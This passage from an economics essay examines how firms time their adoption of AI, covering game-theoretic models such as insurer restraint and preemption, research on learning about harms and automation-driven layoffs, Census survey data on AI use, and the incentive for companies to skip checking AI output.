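| Nobody, because there is no risk | 10 | 13 | 5 | 8 | Both adopt |
| Each insurer that adopts | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | Both wait |
| Both insurers, once either adopts | 10 | 9 | 1 | 4 | Both wait or both adopt |
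| The public | 10 | 13 | 5 | 8 | Both adopt |

When the loss falls on the adopter, any loss above 3 makes both insurers wait, without either having to trust the other. In the third row, one insurer's failure might cause a scandal that drives customers away from the whole industry. Waiting doesn't protect an insurer from its rival's failure, so it will wait only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. The same problem weakens restraint in Tan's model, where a catastrophe hits both countries. If the loss falls on the public, it doesn't restrain either insurer.

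In this example, AI only moves customers from one insurer to the other. If it also made claims cheaper or faster, customers would lose something when both insurers waited.

### Why identical firms adopt at different times

Companies also choose when to adopt AI. Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) models two identical firms that can each buy a cost-saving technology. A firm that waits gives up profit but pays less for the technology.

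To illustrate the model, suppose two firms each earn 10 a year before either adopts the technology. If only one adopts, it earns 16 and its rival earns 8. If both adopt, each earns 11. The technology costs 60 today, its price falls at a rate of 20% a year, and the interest rate is 10%. Waiting therefore saves about 30% of the price per year, and a firm should adopt once that saving has fallen to the yearly profit it gives up by waiting.

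The first adopter gains 6 a year (16 instead of 10), so it adopts when the price reaches 20, after 5.5 years. The second gains only 3 (11 instead of 8), so it waits until the price reaches 10, after 9 years. Although the firms are identical and know everything about the technology, they adopt at different dates because adopting is worth less once a competitor has done it. Reinganum showed in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* that this holds even with infinitely many firms.

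Reinganum's firms commit to their dates at the start. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped that assumption. If one firm plans to adopt after 5.5 years, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. This continues until going first is worth no more than going second. In the example, the first adoption then happens after only 1.1 years, at a price of 48 instead of 20. The table gives the present value of each firm's profits:

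| | First adoption | Second adoption | First adopter | Second adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever adopts | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| Dates fixed in advance | 5.5 years | 9 years | 102.7 | 96.6 |
| Each firm can preempt the other | 1.1 years | 9 years | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Both wait and adopt together | 14.5 years | 14.5 years | 101.6 | 101.6 |

With these numbers, preemption eliminates the gain from going first and leaves both firms worse off than if nobody had invented the technology. Adopting together after 14.5 years would be better for both, but either firm could get 102.7 by adopting alone after 5.5 years. Fudenberg and Tirole found that joint late adoption can last if the gain from preemption is small enough. If a lone adopter earned 15 a year instead of 16, adopting alone would be worth only 101.2, and both firms could wait.

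There is some evidence that companies adopt technology early to preempt a rival. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of this research, describes a study of American newspapers that could switch to offset presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new presses. But a study of British firms buying computer-controlled machine tools found little sign that the order of adoption mattered. Firm size and price expectations mattered more.

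### Waiting to learn from a competitor's mistakes

When nobody knows whether a technology works, a firm can wait for a competitor to try it. Suppose a successful adoption is worth 6, a failed one costs 4, and copying a competitor's success a year later is worth 4.5 because of the delay. If the chance of success is 60%, going first is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 2.7. If the chance is 80%, going first is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3.6. The firm should let its competitor go first whenever the chance of success is below about 73%.

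Below that level, each firm wants the other to take the risk, as in a game of chicken, and the whole industry may wait for someone else to adopt first. Hoppe describes a model in which there is a chance that no firm ever adopts. In one of Hoppe's own models, a slightly lower chance of success can make both firms better off, because they stop trying to preempt each other and wait instead.

Companies often take years to adopt a new technology. Engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, in 1949, but no major American steel producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for 80% of American capacity. Fast technical progress can add to the delay, because a company that expects a much better version soon has less reason to buy the current one. An insurer that spends a year fitting one AI model into its claims department may see several better ones come out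 before it finishes.

### How fast should a whole economy adopt?

An insurer that waits to adopt AI learns whether it works for insurers, but a government may also want to know whether AI harms people who never chose to use it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast adoption should spread across an economy while society learns about such harms.

In one model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without such a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and expand as confidence grows.

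In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and any danger takes 20 years on average to become apparent. Half the sectors using a dangerous technology would be unable to stop, and yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Full adoption should then take about 40 years, and by the paper's formulas, only 3% of the economy should be using the technology after 20 years.

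If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful, since the damage grows with its capabilities. Delaying adoption also sacrifices less, because most of the benefits lie in the distant future.

The slowness comes partly from the new technology starting out no better than the old. But even if it were 20% better from the first day, the formulas would still give about 35 years.

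Companies left to themselves adopt AI much faster when they bear only part of the damage. In the paper's example, a sector's own damage is the square root of the damage to society, and 92% of the economy uses the technology after 30 years, compared with a best level of 29%. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation could be very profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on AI can delay adoption but not change its order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider taxes that differ between sectors, or a temporary ban in the sectors where AI could do the most harm.

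### Learning by adopting

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) argues that some harms appear only when many people use the technology. For example, a laboratory test may show that a social media algorithm is harmless to each user, but not what happens once millions of people change their behaviour in response to it. This challenges the case for slow adoption, which assumes that society learns about harms simply by waiting.

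Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and the government values the second period at 90% of the first. If the government could learn nothing, it would allow AI only when the chance of harm was below 33%. If it can learn by adopting AI and can reverse the decision, it should adopt fully whenever that chance is below 49%. (The January 2024 draft gives a higher limit because of a sign error in the formula.) Between 33% and 49%, AI is expected to do more damage than good in the first period, but finding out whether it is harmful is worth that loss.

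If adoption is irreversible, learning makes optimists more careful and pessimists bolder:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption without learning | With learning by adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 78% |
| 35% | 0% | 46% |

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the effects of AI can be undone and whether using it reveals problems in time, and both vary by use. A company can switch off a chatbot that gives customers bad advice, and it will learn of the problem only from customers. The effects of AI on a generation of pupils are much harder to undo, and Acemoglu and Lensman give secondary education as an example of a use that may be irreversible. Gans's argument is weakest for a catastrophe, because the first clear signal might be the catastrophe itself.

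In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting with learning by adopting. They conclude that a government should cap how much a technology can grow in each period and adjust the cap as information arrives. The government doesn't need to know what the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company is better informed than the government and more eager to expand, so the government has no reason to object if the company chooses to grow more slowly than the cap allows.

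### When competitors automate too much

Acemoglu and Lensman model one representative company per sector, so competitors don't push each other to adopt AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, add that pressure. In their model, a company that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but the dismissed workers then spend less, and the lost sales are spread across every company in the industry.

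Suppose a task costs 1 when a worker does it and 0.3 when AI does. Each further task is harder to automate than the last. Dismissed workers replace 30% of their lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales for every automated task. With seven companies, each bears only 0.05 of the sales that its own automation destroys. By the paper's formulas:

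| Number of companies | Share of tasks automated | Profit gained per job, as a share of the wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6% |
| Very many | 70% | None |

A single company automates 35% of its tasks, which is also the best level for any number of companies acting together. Competing companies automate more, until the profit from automation disappears. Each company would automate this much whatever the others did, so promises of restraint don't help. If every task were equally easy to automate and automation reduced sales by more than it saved in wages, the companies would be in a pure prisoner's dilemma and would replace every worker.

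Better AI makes the problem worse in this model, because each company hopes to take market share from the others and none succeeds. A universal basic income would help the workers but wouldn't change any company's decision. A tax on each automated task, equal to the loss the company imposes on its competitors, would fix the problem. In the example with seven companies, the tax would be 30% of the wage. A country that introduced the tax alone might drive automation abroad, so governments also have a reason to wait for each other.

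The size of the effect depends on the assumption that people spend half their income on the products of one industry, which few people do. If they spent 2%, the companies would automate at most 1.4 percentage points too much. Most of the lost sales would then fall on other industries, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem. They accept that automation has not yet displaced workers on the scale their model requires. The trap also disappears if dismissed workers soon find jobs that pay as well.

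### How many companies use AI, and what they have gained

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% of them had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* uses the Bureau's data to report that use by this broader measure grew from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

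Large companies adopt AI sooner. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an average of 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI over the six surveys to October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau study, found that the companies using AI at the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers, and that 57% of those companies used it in three business functions or fewer.

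Other sources give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, but Ramp's customers may not be typical. The Census Bureau's sample represents all American employers, including the many very small ones, so it is the best guide to the economy as a whole.

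The measured effects are small so far. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The survey predates most of the advances of 2026.

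The Census Bureau's winter survey also found little effect on employment. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of businesses saw no change because of AI, 2.3% saw an increase and 2.0% a decrease. But these figures count businesses rather than jobs, so a few very large layoffs would barely change them. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of them unnecessary and predicted that "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion" within a year.

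If most companies have gained nothing measurable from AI, some may have adopted it because they feared falling behind. Many others may just be trying out a cheap tool, which would fit the 1.5 hours a week. Adoption rates can't separate these motives. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that competitive pressure speeds up adoption. But elsewhere in their paper they describe it as a study of firms under scrutiny over labour issues, which is a different kind of pressure.

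Companies also don't seem to be adopting AI faster than they planned. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that at the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and that actual use in June matched this. More than 20% planned to use it in the first half of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that use was still between 17% and 20% in the months up to early May.

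### When nobody checks the work

A company can adopt AI slowly and still use it carelessly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that AI lowers the cost of doing a task much faster than people can lower the cost of checking the result. This would explain why the first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As companies give AI longer tasks, checking takes up more of the total cost, and skipping it becomes more tempting.

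Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 2% of cases. Each error does 500 of damage, of which the company bears 100 and outsiders the rest:

| How the company does the task | Cost to the company | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A person does it | 10 | 10 |
| AI does it and a person catches every error | 7 | 7 |
| AI does it and nobody checks | 3 | 11 |

The company saves the most by not checking, although that is the worst option for everyone together. Its rivals have the same incentive, and any company that pays for checks has to charge more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends making companies liable for such damage. If the company had to pay the full 500, skipping the checks would cost it 11, so it would pay for them. Using a second AI system to check the first is cheaper, but both may miss the same errors.

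Liability works only if the damage can be traced to a company that can pay for it. The cyberattacks by AI agents that alarmed Amodei in September show how harm from AI can fall on people who had no say in its use, although they involved an AI developer rather than a company adopting AI. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about their failures, which makes it harder for competitors to learn by waiting.

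### How adoption feeds the national race and the developers' race

A government that sees AI use as a source of national strength may pay companies to adopt sooner, which makes them less deterred by the losses they risk. In the insurance example, a subsidy of 1 raises the expected loss that insurers will accept from 3 to 4. At an expected loss of 3.5, both insurers would wait and earn 10 each without the subsidy, but adopt and earn 5.5 each with it. China's adoption targets could have a similar effect if officials press companies to meet them. Promoting early adoption makes sense if wider use benefits people outside the companies, or if it reveals harms while the country can still reverse course. A government could get both benefits at lower risk by promoting adoption where mistakes are easy to undo.

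Companies that use AI also help fund the race to build it, because their subscriptions pay for developers' chips and staff before anyone reaches AGI. This income is an interim return in the RAND model, where even a small extra profit from racing can undo restraint. If companies switch quickly to whichever AI model is best, a developer that delays a release loses revenue at once, which makes pacing more expensive. If companies take a year to change suppliers, a six-week delay costs the developer much less.

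Customers can also reward developers for caution. An insurer that would have to pay for a model's failures has reason to prefer a well-tested model, even if it comes out later. It has no such reason when others bear the harm, so rules that make adopters liable would also give developers a commercial reason to test more.

Slow adoption also reduces what a country gains by developing AI first. At the past year's pace, half of American businesses would be using AI around the end of 2029, although adoption often speeds up once it begins. Amodei thinks the United States leads China by a year or less. If companies take several years to put a new capability to use, a lead that short will be gone before most of them do so, and the economic advantage of developing AI first will be small. This doesn't apply to a military advantage or to AI that improves itself, since neither depends on companies changing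 how they work.
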